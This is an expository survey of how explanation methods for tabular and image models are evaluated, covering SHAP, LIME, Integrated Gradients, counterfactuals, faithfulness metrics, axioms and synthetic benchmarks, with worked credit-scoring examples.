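# How explanation methods for tabular and image models are evaluated

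## Trained models, three kinds of explanation, and the parts of an evaluation

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and returns information about how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. The field that studies these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. It developed because many accurate models contain millions of learned parameters, too many for anyone to follow a prediction through them by hand. Different methods can return conflicting explanations for the same model and the same input, so a user needs grounds for preferring one to another. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that these grounds are hard to find, because a correct explanation to compare against would require knowledge of the model's internal workings, which the user lacks.

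A trained model is a function with fixed parameters that turns each input into a class or a number. A classifier fitted to past loans takes the figures in an application and returns "good risk" or "bad risk". A regressor fitted to laboratory tests takes the ingredients of a concrete mix and returns a predicted strength. An evaluator tracks one number, called the score. For a regressor, the score is the output. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class or the logit, the value the model converts into that probability. The choice matters because the conversion shrinks differences between large logits. A rise in the logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while a rise from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.998.

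### One applicant and one photograph

Take an invented credit model with three features: the number of credit inquiries in the past six months, the average age of the applicant's accounts in years, and the number of accounts opened in the past year. Its logit for "bad risk" is

*z* = 0.2 + 0.4 × inquiries − 0.2 × account age + 0.3 × new accounts,

and it predicts "bad risk" whenever *z* is above zero. The average applicant has one inquiry, accounts six years old and two new accounts, which gives *z* = 0. One particular applicant has five inquiries, accounts four years old and one new account. For her *z* = 1.7, a probability of 0.85, and the bank refuses the loan.

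An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Relative to the average applicant, the inquiries contribute +1.6, the account age +0.4 and the new accounts −0.3, for a total of 1.7.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a chosen output different from the original. If the applicant had no inquiries and everything else stayed the same, her logit would fall to −0.3 and the prediction would become "good risk". The same prediction would result if her accounts were thirteen years old instead of four. Both counterfactuals are valid and change a single feature, but she would have to wait nine years for the older accounts. For a regressor, someone must first decide what counts as a different output. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, requires a prediction higher than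 the original by 20% of the target's range.

A preferred sample is an input generated because the model shows a specified behaviour on it, such as predicting "bad risk" with high confidence. It need not start from any applicant. For the invented model, such samples would be fictitious applicants with many inquiries and young accounts, several of them new. Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, generate preferred samples with a guidance function, which is low for inputs where the model shows the behaviour, and an algorithm that draws inputs mostly from the low regions. They also generate inputs on which two models disagree, or on which a small change in the model's parameters would flip the prediction.

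These outputs take a different form for image models. Suppose that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels a photograph "goldfish". The attribution is then a heatmap over the pixels, and a counterfactual is an altered photograph that the model labels as something else, such as "snail". To produce preferred samples, Kıral and colleagues generated images that ResNet50 classifies as goldfish and found that most contained orange regions, often with a small dark patch resembling an eye. Images generated for "snail" tended to contain curved, antenna-like shapes. The generated images are evidence about which visual patterns go with a label in general, but they don't explain the model's decision about a particular photograph.

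Reviews of the field classify explanations differently. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into 14 categories by the form of the output, with no separate category for counterfactuals. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses three categories: attributions, representative examples, and simpler models that stand in for the original.

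Here, "probing" always means choosing or generating inputs for a model and examining its outputs. Counterfactual search and guided generation both do this, as do many attribution methods. In research on neural networks, the word often refers instead to training a small classifier on the hidden activations, the intermediate values inside a network, to find out whether they encode some property such as the position of an object.

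### How the common attribution methods work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many perturbed copies of the input and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple model to these scores, usually a linear one with few features, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. On photographs, LIME usually switches whole patches of neighbouring pixels on and off, because there are too many single pixels and each is too small to matter.

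SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who jointly produced it. The method starts from a reference in which no feature has its actual value, then sets the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. Each feature's SHAP value is the average change it produces over all possible orders. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so software estimates the average from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

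Gradient methods compute the derivative of the score with respect to each input value, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel or feature changes very slightly. In a neural network, one backward pass computes all the derivatives, so these methods need little computation. They give nothing useful for models built from decision trees, because the output of these models is constant between jumps and its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere.

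Integrated Gradients computes derivatives of the score along a straight line from a baseline input *b*, such as a black image, to the actual input *x*. The attribution of feature *i* is its change, *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, multiplied by the average derivative with respect to that feature. The attributions sum to the difference between the score at *x* and the score at *b*.

For the invented credit model, the gradient consists of the feature weights: 0.4 for inquiries, −0.2 for account age, and 0.3 for new accounts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with the average applicant as reference, both return the +1.6, +0.4 and −0.3 given above. By size, the gradient ranks new accounts second and account age last, while the other two methods swap them. All three methods are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients describe why this applicant's score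 differs from the average applicant's. Disagreement between attributions is therefore not, on its own, evidence that one of them misdescribes the model.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and simplicity

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or generated sample reflects the model's own behaviour. Theorists have given it several competing exact definitions. Plausibility is the degree to which a generated sample resembles real data. A sample can easily have one without the other. A fictitious applicant with forty inquiries in six months resembles nobody in a bank's files, but the invented model does give her a very high score, and the sample correctly shows that the score has no ceiling. It is harder to notice when a sample is plausible but unfaithful. A generator trained on real applications could supply fictitious applicants who look right in every detail, including details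 that have no influence on the model's score. Those details come from the generator and its training data, but a reader could mistake them for facts about the credit model.

Perceived plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is also a separate matter. If a heatmap for a goldfish photograph highlights the rim of the bowl, the explanation method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model recognises goldfish by their bowls. A viewer can't tell which from the heatmap alone. Dembinsky and colleagues lay out the four combinations of sound or flawed model with sound or flawed explanation, and a viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. Nauta and colleagues accordingly treat agreement with the model ("correctness") and agreement with human expectation ("coherence") as different properties that need different tests. Confusing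 the two matters in practice because choosing methods whose heatmaps look sensible favours those that conceal a model's mistakes.

An explanation method is stable if small changes to an input that barely change the model's output also barely change the explanation. Users tend to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, which is unsafe if the method is unstable. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable. Instability is also hard to interpret, because it may come from the method or from a model whose behaviour changes sharply near that input.

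Subhash and colleagues define simplicity by the cognitive effort needed to understand an explanation, but observe that the formulas in use all measure some form of size, such as the number of features listed. Simplicity often conflicts with faithfulness. For example, a credit model may use all 23 of its features, and a list of the top three leaves out the other 20. For counterfactuals, size is measured as sparsity, the number or share of features changed. Evaluators usually report it with proximity, the distance between the input and its counterfactual.

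Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity, and that papers using the same term can define it with different formulas. Readers therefore have to check the formula to know what an experiment measured. Their survey reduces the evaluated properties to four, while Nauta's review has twelve.

### The parts of a protocol

Anyone who compares explanation methods has to make at least these choices:

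- the dataset, including how to split, scale and encode it;
- the trained model that the methods are to explain;
- the explanation methods and their settings;
- the metric;
- the baseline value, which replaces a feature or pixel that the evaluator removes;
- the rule for averaging many results into one comparison.

Any part of an evaluation can change its outcome. Furman and colleagues complain that studies of counterfactuals differ in data splits, encodings, constraints, metrics and models all at once, so a reported improvement may come from the set-up rather than the method. Their protocol holds these constant. It uses five-fold cross-validation, scales continuous features to run from 0 to 1 and, for classification, averages results over two models, a logistic regression and a small neural network. This makes the comparison fair among the methods tested, but does not show that the ranking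 would hold for a third model.

Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for evaluating explanations without human participants, and grouped the metrics into 41 families. Other evaluations rely on people, either domain experts working on a real task or lay participants working on a simplified one.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a feature's contribution, as the credit example shows. Account age contributed +0.4 to the refused applicant's score when the baseline was the average applicant, but it contributes −0.8 when the baseline is zero for every feature. Both numbers are right, because a four-year-old account raises the risk relative to the average of six years and lowers it relative to a brand-new account. For images, the usual baselines are black, the mean colour and a blur. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns exactly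 zero to every black pixel, even if the black region is the object the model recognises. When an evaluator replaces pixels to measure the fall in the score, the patched image may also be an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and the patch itself may cause part of the fall.

Averaging scores across datasets can by itself decide how methods rank. Suppose method A scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 on three datasets and method B scores 0.6 on each. B has the higher mean, but A scores higher on two of the three datasets.

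### The standard datasets

Most comparisons draw on a small stock of public datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Features | Usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Numeric and categorical census answers | Classify income as above or below $50,000 |
| HELOC | 10,459 applications | 23, numeric and ordinal | Classify repayment risk on a home-equity credit line |
| German Credit | 1,000 applicants | Numeric and categorical | Classify credit risk |
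| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 borrowers | 10, numeric | Classify serious late payment within two years |
| Concrete | 1,030 mixes | 8, numeric | Predict compressive strength (regression) |
| California Housing | 20,640 districts | 8, numeric | Predict median house value (regression) |
| MNIST | 70,000 images | 28 × 28 greyscale pixels | Classify handwritten digits |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 images | 32 × 32 colour pixels | Classify ten kinds of object |
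| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | About 1.28 million training photographs | Colour pixels, varying size | Classify 1,000 kinds of object |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of faces | Colour pixels | Classify 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling |

Datasets with the same name can contain different data. The Adult dataset in Furman and colleagues' benchmark has 32,561 rows, the size of the usual training file. But their version of Give Me Some Credit has 16,714 rows, half of them late payers, whereas late payers make up about 7% of the full file. A model trained on the balanced version will tend to predict late payment more readily, so finding counterfactuals for the two versions is not the same problem. Regression is less common throughout, and only five of that benchmark's 18 datasets have a number as the target.

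### How often researchers have evaluated their methods

The standard count for the field's early years comes from Nauta and colleagues, who searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few well-chosen examples, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies recruited domain experts, so about one paper in twenty overall did. The share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

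The 58% figure makes evaluation in the field look somewhat more thorough than it is. Seventy-three papers measured only one of the review's twelve properties, often coherence, which is the match between an explanation and human expectations. Many authors therefore quantified how plausible explanations seemed without testing their faithfulness to the model.

Later counts use different measures, so the counts can't be combined to show a trend. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, 11% included user studies, and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, which had become the property papers most often claimed to test. The 56% includes papers whether or not their evaluations were sound. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers, and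 its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of only 25.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower rate of human testing, 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers). They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read only the 253 papers that matched, so they would have missed studies reported only in the body of a paper. They also drew on a far broader pool than a handful of conferences. Since the other two reviews found 22% and 11%, 0.7% is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate.

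Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated whether explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

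## What theory says an evaluation of faithfulness can measure

Users can reasonably be unsure how to check an explanation, because competing definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Mathematical work on these definitions shows why the rankings conflict and which questions about a model users can answer from an attribution.

### Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

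Infidelity treats an attribution as a set of predictions about the score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as follows. The evaluator subtracts an amount *I* from the input *x*, and the score *s* changes by *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*). To get the change that the attribution *φ* predicts, multiply each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted from that feature and add the results, which gives *φ*·*I*. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions,

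INFD(*φ*) = E[(*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²],

where E is the average over whatever perturbations the evaluator chooses. Lower values are better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a reason, which is a set *R* of features that an explanation singles out as important. Both come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, which itself describes the measurement of faithfulness as a matter for further research. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write the two formulas in this form:

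COMP(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

SUFF(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the reason makes the score fall sharply. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the reason is kept, so a lower value is better, despite the name. An evaluator can delete words from a text, but has to replace features in a table or an image with baseline values.

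A small example shows how the formulas differ. Suppose *s*(*x*) = 0.6 × max(*x*₁, *x*₂) + 0.3 × *x*₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The score is 0.9. The features *x*₁ and *x*₂ are substitutes, since either alone contributes the full 0.6.

| Reason | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
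|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*x*₁} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {*x*₃} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

{*x*₃} ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score more than removing *x*₁, whose loss *x*₂ makes up for. {*x*₁} ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score by itself. Both rankings are correct about the model.

Infidelity can even reverse its ranking of attributions when the evaluator removes a different number of features at once. In this example, removing a feature changes its value from 1 to 0, so an attribution's prediction is the sum of the numbers it gives to the removed features. The table compares three attributions when the evaluator removes one feature at a time and when the evaluator removes two.

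| Attribution | Infidelity, single features | Infidelity, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| (0, 0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.12 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0) | 0.09 | 0 |

The Shapley values split the 0.6 between *x*₁ and *x*₂, so they predict that removing *x*₁ alone lowers the score by 0.3, but the score doesn't change. The attribution (0, 0, 0.3) correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it predicts no change when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are removed together, and the score falls by 0.6. An attribution that correctly predicts the effect of removing every pair must assign zero to *x*₃, although *x*₃ always adds 0.3 to the score.

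So no list of three numbers can predict the effect of every removal, even for this simple function. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and also proves a positive result for methods that attribute to groups. In the example, giving 0.6 to the group {*x*₁, *x*₂} and 0.3 to *x*₃ correctly predicts the effect of removing either group as a whole.

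The dependence on the choice of perturbations is general too. Yeh and colleagues work out which attribution minimises infidelity for several kinds of perturbation:

- For very small changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient.
- When the evaluator replaces single features, it is occlusion, the fall in the score when each feature goes alone.
- When the evaluator replaces all features at once, any attribution that sums to the total change is optimal, including Integrated Gradients.
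- For random subsets with a particular weighting from game theory, it is the Shapley values.

An evaluator who compares SHAP with occlusion by removing single features has therefore decided the result in advance. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel still carry most of its information. This argument is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about images that isn't part of the formula.

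### What an explanation is taken to claim

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment rule defines which response of the score counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses one comparison, the input without the reason, and a fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour. Infidelity uses many comparisons, and the squared error in each counts against the explanation. The final number is the mean of these errors.

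Aggregation can matter as much as the other two parts. Faithfulness correlation removes random subsets of features and computes the correlation between the drop in the model's score and the sum of the removed features' attributions. If every attribution were ten times too large, this correlation would not change, but infidelity would penalise the error heavily.

They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score and some input, the criteria rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. Using an invented model with four yes-or-no features, they prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. The model's score never falls when a feature switches on, so reversals can occur even when the model isn't erratic. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but finding out how often metrics disagree on real models requires experiments.

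Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because the same explanation can be interpreted as making different claims about the model. They reject the accounts on which the criteria rest on rival concepts of faithfulness or measure the same quantity imperfectly. On their view, the criteria all require the explanation's claim to be accurate, but the explanation leaves that claim unspecified. A list of important features might mean that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice for it. An attribution might be a forecast of score changes or only a ranking. An evaluator has to specify the claim before checking it, and the right way to do so depends on what the explanation is for.

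This account fits the max example well, but it is less certain to hold for the whole field. The framework admits only criteria based on the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, so some common ground among them was inevitable. It excludes procedures that retrain the model, as well as a rival concept of faithfulness that requires an explanation to describe the computation inside the network.

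Regression poses a further difficulty, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency assume that a higher score means more support for the output being explained. A class probability has this direction, but a predicted quantity need not. If a model predicts a strength of 40 megapascals for a concrete mix, and the prediction falls without the cement and rises without the water, it isn't clear which change supports an explanation that names both. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their framework to scores with a direction. They say that for other regression outputs, someone would first have to specify which changes support the explanation. They note that criteria based on the absolute size of the change don't depend on direction.

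### The reasons a bank gives for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a case where the law requires faithful explanations. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the regulation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given in a refusal notice. It groups related features into factors and compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would, so they can ask whether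 the legal setting supports each choice behind it. They examine two choices about the comparisons and leave the assessment rule and the aggregation to later work.

The lending setting gives grounds for choosing the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the application, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both considerations favour a reference close to the approval threshold. An example in the official interpretation also supports this choice, since it compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

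The choice of reference can change the main reason given to the applicant. In the invented credit model from the previous section, the average applicant is exactly on the threshold. Inquiries are the main reason for the refusal, at +1.6, when the refused applicant is compared with that average. If the reference's accounts are instead fifteen years old and everything else about it stays the same, the main reason becomes account age, at +2.2.

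The other choice, how to treat factors that act together, remains open. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (borrowing close to one's limits) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency independently adds 3, and inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

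Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always solve this problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing. The ranking would then attribute no effect to either factor, just as removing *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone left the score unchanged in the max example. The regulation doesn't resolve this, because it prescribes no single method for selecting reasons and doesn't require lenders to describe how a factor counted against the applicant.

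### Axioms for attributions

Another way to judge a method is to prove that it always has certain properties, whatever the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, set out the best-known of these axioms for attributions relative to a baseline *b*:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*b*).
- Sensitivity: if *x* and *b* differ in only one feature and their scores differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion condition gives zero to any feature that never affects the score.
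- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their internal construction.

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance but can violate sensitivity. If a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at a feature value of 2 is zero, even though the feature accounts for the whole difference in score from a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives between 0 and 2 and gives the feature an attribution of 1. It satisfies all three axioms. Completeness implies the main part of sensitivity, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the entire change in score.

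A set of axioms can be so strict that only one method satisfies it, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows for Integrated Gradients. Users who adopt the method then know exactly what they are accepting, but not whether the axioms suit their question. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) grant that axioms like sensitivity are meaningful sanity checks but object that they don't define what makes an explanation correct. The max example supports their objection. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to 0.9, which both (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0, 0) do, and the other two axioms don't exclude (0.9, 0, 0) at that input. Completeness does exclude (0, 0, 0.3), the attribution with the lowest infidelity for single removals.

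### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that completeness can make an attribution useless for a common purpose. Their user wants to know how the score would respond if one feature of *x* moved a little, for instance whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a condition they call linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution equals what the method would give for that feature's function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. (In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), linearity instead means that the attributions for a weighted vote of several models are the weighted sum of the attributions for each.)

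A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal *s*(*x*) − *s*(*b*), say 0.5, regardless of how the model behaves at other points. One model's output might rise steadily from *b* through *x*, while another's might climb well above *s*(*x*) and be falling again by *x*. The attribution is +0.5 in both, although raising the feature slightly from *x* increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. In a flexible enough class of models, every combination of local behaviour and attribution value occurs in some model.

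Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the model is rising or falling near *x*. Any such rule has a worst-case probability of being correct among rising models, and another among falling models. These two probabilities sum to at most 1 by the theorem, and a coin toss already reaches that total with 0.5 for each.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline must give some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. For SHAP, a single training example with such a value is enough, and for Integrated Gradients, an all-black image normally qualifies. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that show the behaviour in question near *x* and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The user has only the attribution as evidence.

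The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) overstates this result when it summarises the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. The theorem also doesn't make SHAP values wrong, because this user asks about the slope at *x*, which SHAP values don't measure.

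A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns worst-case models, which training may never produce. The first of two replies from Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a simple family of one-feature models, *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, for suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

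They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and found the true answers by running the networks on copies of each example with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks and failed on others. On images, every method was near chance. But the image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about heatmaps that people read region by region.

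The result has exceptions. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the user asks only about extremely small changes, the gradient gives the correct answer. In the remaining cases, the user can skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for this approach when the model's slope has a known upper limit *L*. To detect whether moving a feature by up to *δ* can change the output by at least *ε*, the user tries *n* random values and finds the effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ. With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and they estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000.

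Under a different definition of faithfulness, completeness counts in SHAP's favour. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) measures the faithfulness of a classifier's explanations with two probabilities. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same class. Sufficiency, which has a different meaning here from the one above, is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same class. For example, if the explanation for "savannah" is "contains a zebra", other pictures with zebras should also be classified as savannah.

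Unlike LIME, SHAP has perfect consistency, because two inputs with identical attributions must have identical totals and therefore identical scores. The axiom behind this result also leaves SHAP no better than random guessing on another formal test, because the two tests concern different questions.

Dasgupta and colleagues' two probabilities also depend on which inputs occur in practice. Their example is an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. A faithfulness score measured on one population may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and explanation method.

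### Axioms for counterfactuals

Anyone can check part of a counterfactual's faithfulness by running the model on the changed input and seeing whether the output changes. Theory is useful when users ask for more than that. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formulate nine axioms for methods that explain how a classifier's decision could have been different, and prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of them. Each combination that these results and the logical links between the axioms allow can be satisfied by some method.

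No method can meet all three of the following natural demands for every classifier. The method should always return an answer ("success"). The answer should contain only feature values that the person doesn't already have ("novelty"). Those values should guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are ("strong validity").

A lender might approve applicants with exactly one of two properties and refuse everyone with both or neither. An applicant with neither could get approved by acquiring the first property, but only if she doesn't also acquire the second. A method must therefore either give no explanation in this case or settle for "weak validity", which assumes the applicant's other features stay the same. The counterfactuals in the previous section, such as having no inquiries with everything else unchanged, are valid in this weaker sense.

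If a method must give the same explanations to every input with the same decision, it also can't always return a non-empty answer made up of values that none of those inputs has.

Amgoud and Cooper find that the axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual, which fall into two groups. Necessary reasons identify what about the input would have to be different for the decision to change, and sufficient reasons identify changes that would be enough to alter it. In their example, a classifier suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity, and it suggests the beach only on hot days. Heat is therefore a necessary reason for every "beach" suggestion. "Cinema" has no such reason, because no single temperature or activity is shared by all the cases that lead to it.

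Nearly all existing methods belong to one type, which gives sufficient reasons for a single input. Two methods of different types can disagree even when both are correct about a model, so evaluators need to check that two methods answer the same question before comparing them.

The theory covers only classifiers whose features take finitely many values, so it does not directly apply to regression or to continuous features. None of the nine axioms concerns distance or plausibility, so they can't be used to choose between two valid counterfactuals of the same type. Most experimental comparisons are about that choice.

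### One definition or one for each purpose

Infidelity and the pair of probabilities from Dasgupta and colleagues are both attempts at a general measure. Haufe and colleagues also want exact definitions, but they want a separate one for each purpose. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects a hiring model, a physician may ask whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer may ask which inputs the model uses at all. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. In their view, the definition should come before the method and should be based on the needs of the people concerned. They complain that at present an algorithm such as LIME in effect defines the problem it solves.

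They also argue that faithfulness to the model is not enough for most of the purposes people have in mind. They propose, as a necessary condition, that an explanation should give importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the real-world target. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals can all violate this condition by giving importance to a suppressor variable, which is a feature unrelated to the target that the model uses to cancel noise in another feature.

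In such a case the condition conflicts with faithfulness as the other authors understand it. Changing the noise-cancelling feature while holding the rest fixed changes the model's output, so an attribution of zero would meet Haufe and colleagues' condition but misdescribe the model. A lender who must report the factors "actually scored" needs an accurate description of the model. A doctor deciding what to treat needs to know whether changing the feature would change the patient's health, which a description of the model alone can't establish.

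The argument for purpose-specific definitions is stronger. In the max example, each criterion was correct for a different question about the same fully known function, so learning more about the model could not show which was best. But knowing the purpose may not settle the definition either. For example, the detailed legal rules for credit notices did not specify how to treat interacting factors.

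Haufe and colleagues note that developers who are free to choose a metric can pick one that makes their own method look faithful. A single agreed measure would prevent this, but it would also favour whichever method it matched. Shanklin and colleagues instead ask evaluators to report and justify each choice, and Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for the assumptions behind an attribution. Under both proposals, an evaluator could still choose the metric after seeing the results. Preventing that would require fixing the comparisons, the assessment rule and the aggregation beforehand.

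## Experiments in which the correct answer is known in advance

An evaluator who constructs the data or the model can work out what a good explanation should contain before running any explanation method. The credit model and the max function in the previous sections are small enough to check on paper. Researchers have built larger examples by drawing data from a chosen distribution or by setting a network's weights by hand. They also randomise the weights of trained networks, in which case they know only that the explanation should change.

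### Data from a known distribution

Many metrics depend on what a model would output on average if some features kept their values and the rest were unknown. This average is hard to estimate from a real dataset, because few rows or none share the fixed values. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid the problem with XAI-Bench, a software library that generates its own data. A typical experiment has four steps:

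1. Draw the features from a normal distribution in which each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*.
2. Compute a label from the features with a chosen function, such as a weighted sum, and rescale the labels to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Train a model on these data.
4. Run the explanation methods and compute each metric, using the exact distribution of the unknown features given the known ones.

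With two features, for instance, the distribution of *x*₁ given *x*₂ is normal with mean *ρx*₂ and variance 1 − *ρ*². If *ρ* = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 2, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.75. The evaluator can draw any number of values from this distribution and average the model's outputs over them.

Liu and colleagues compared seven explanation methods and a control that returns random numbers. The table gives most of their results for a neural network trained on correlated features (*ρ* = 0.5), with labels that are sums of nonlinear functions. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features. MAPLE combines local explanations with similar training examples, L2X selects informative features, and breakDown greedily picks the features with the largest effect on the output.

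| Method | Exact Shapley (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher) | Monotonicity (higher) | Retraining (higher) | Infidelity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | 0.025 |
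| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | 0.126 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.114 |

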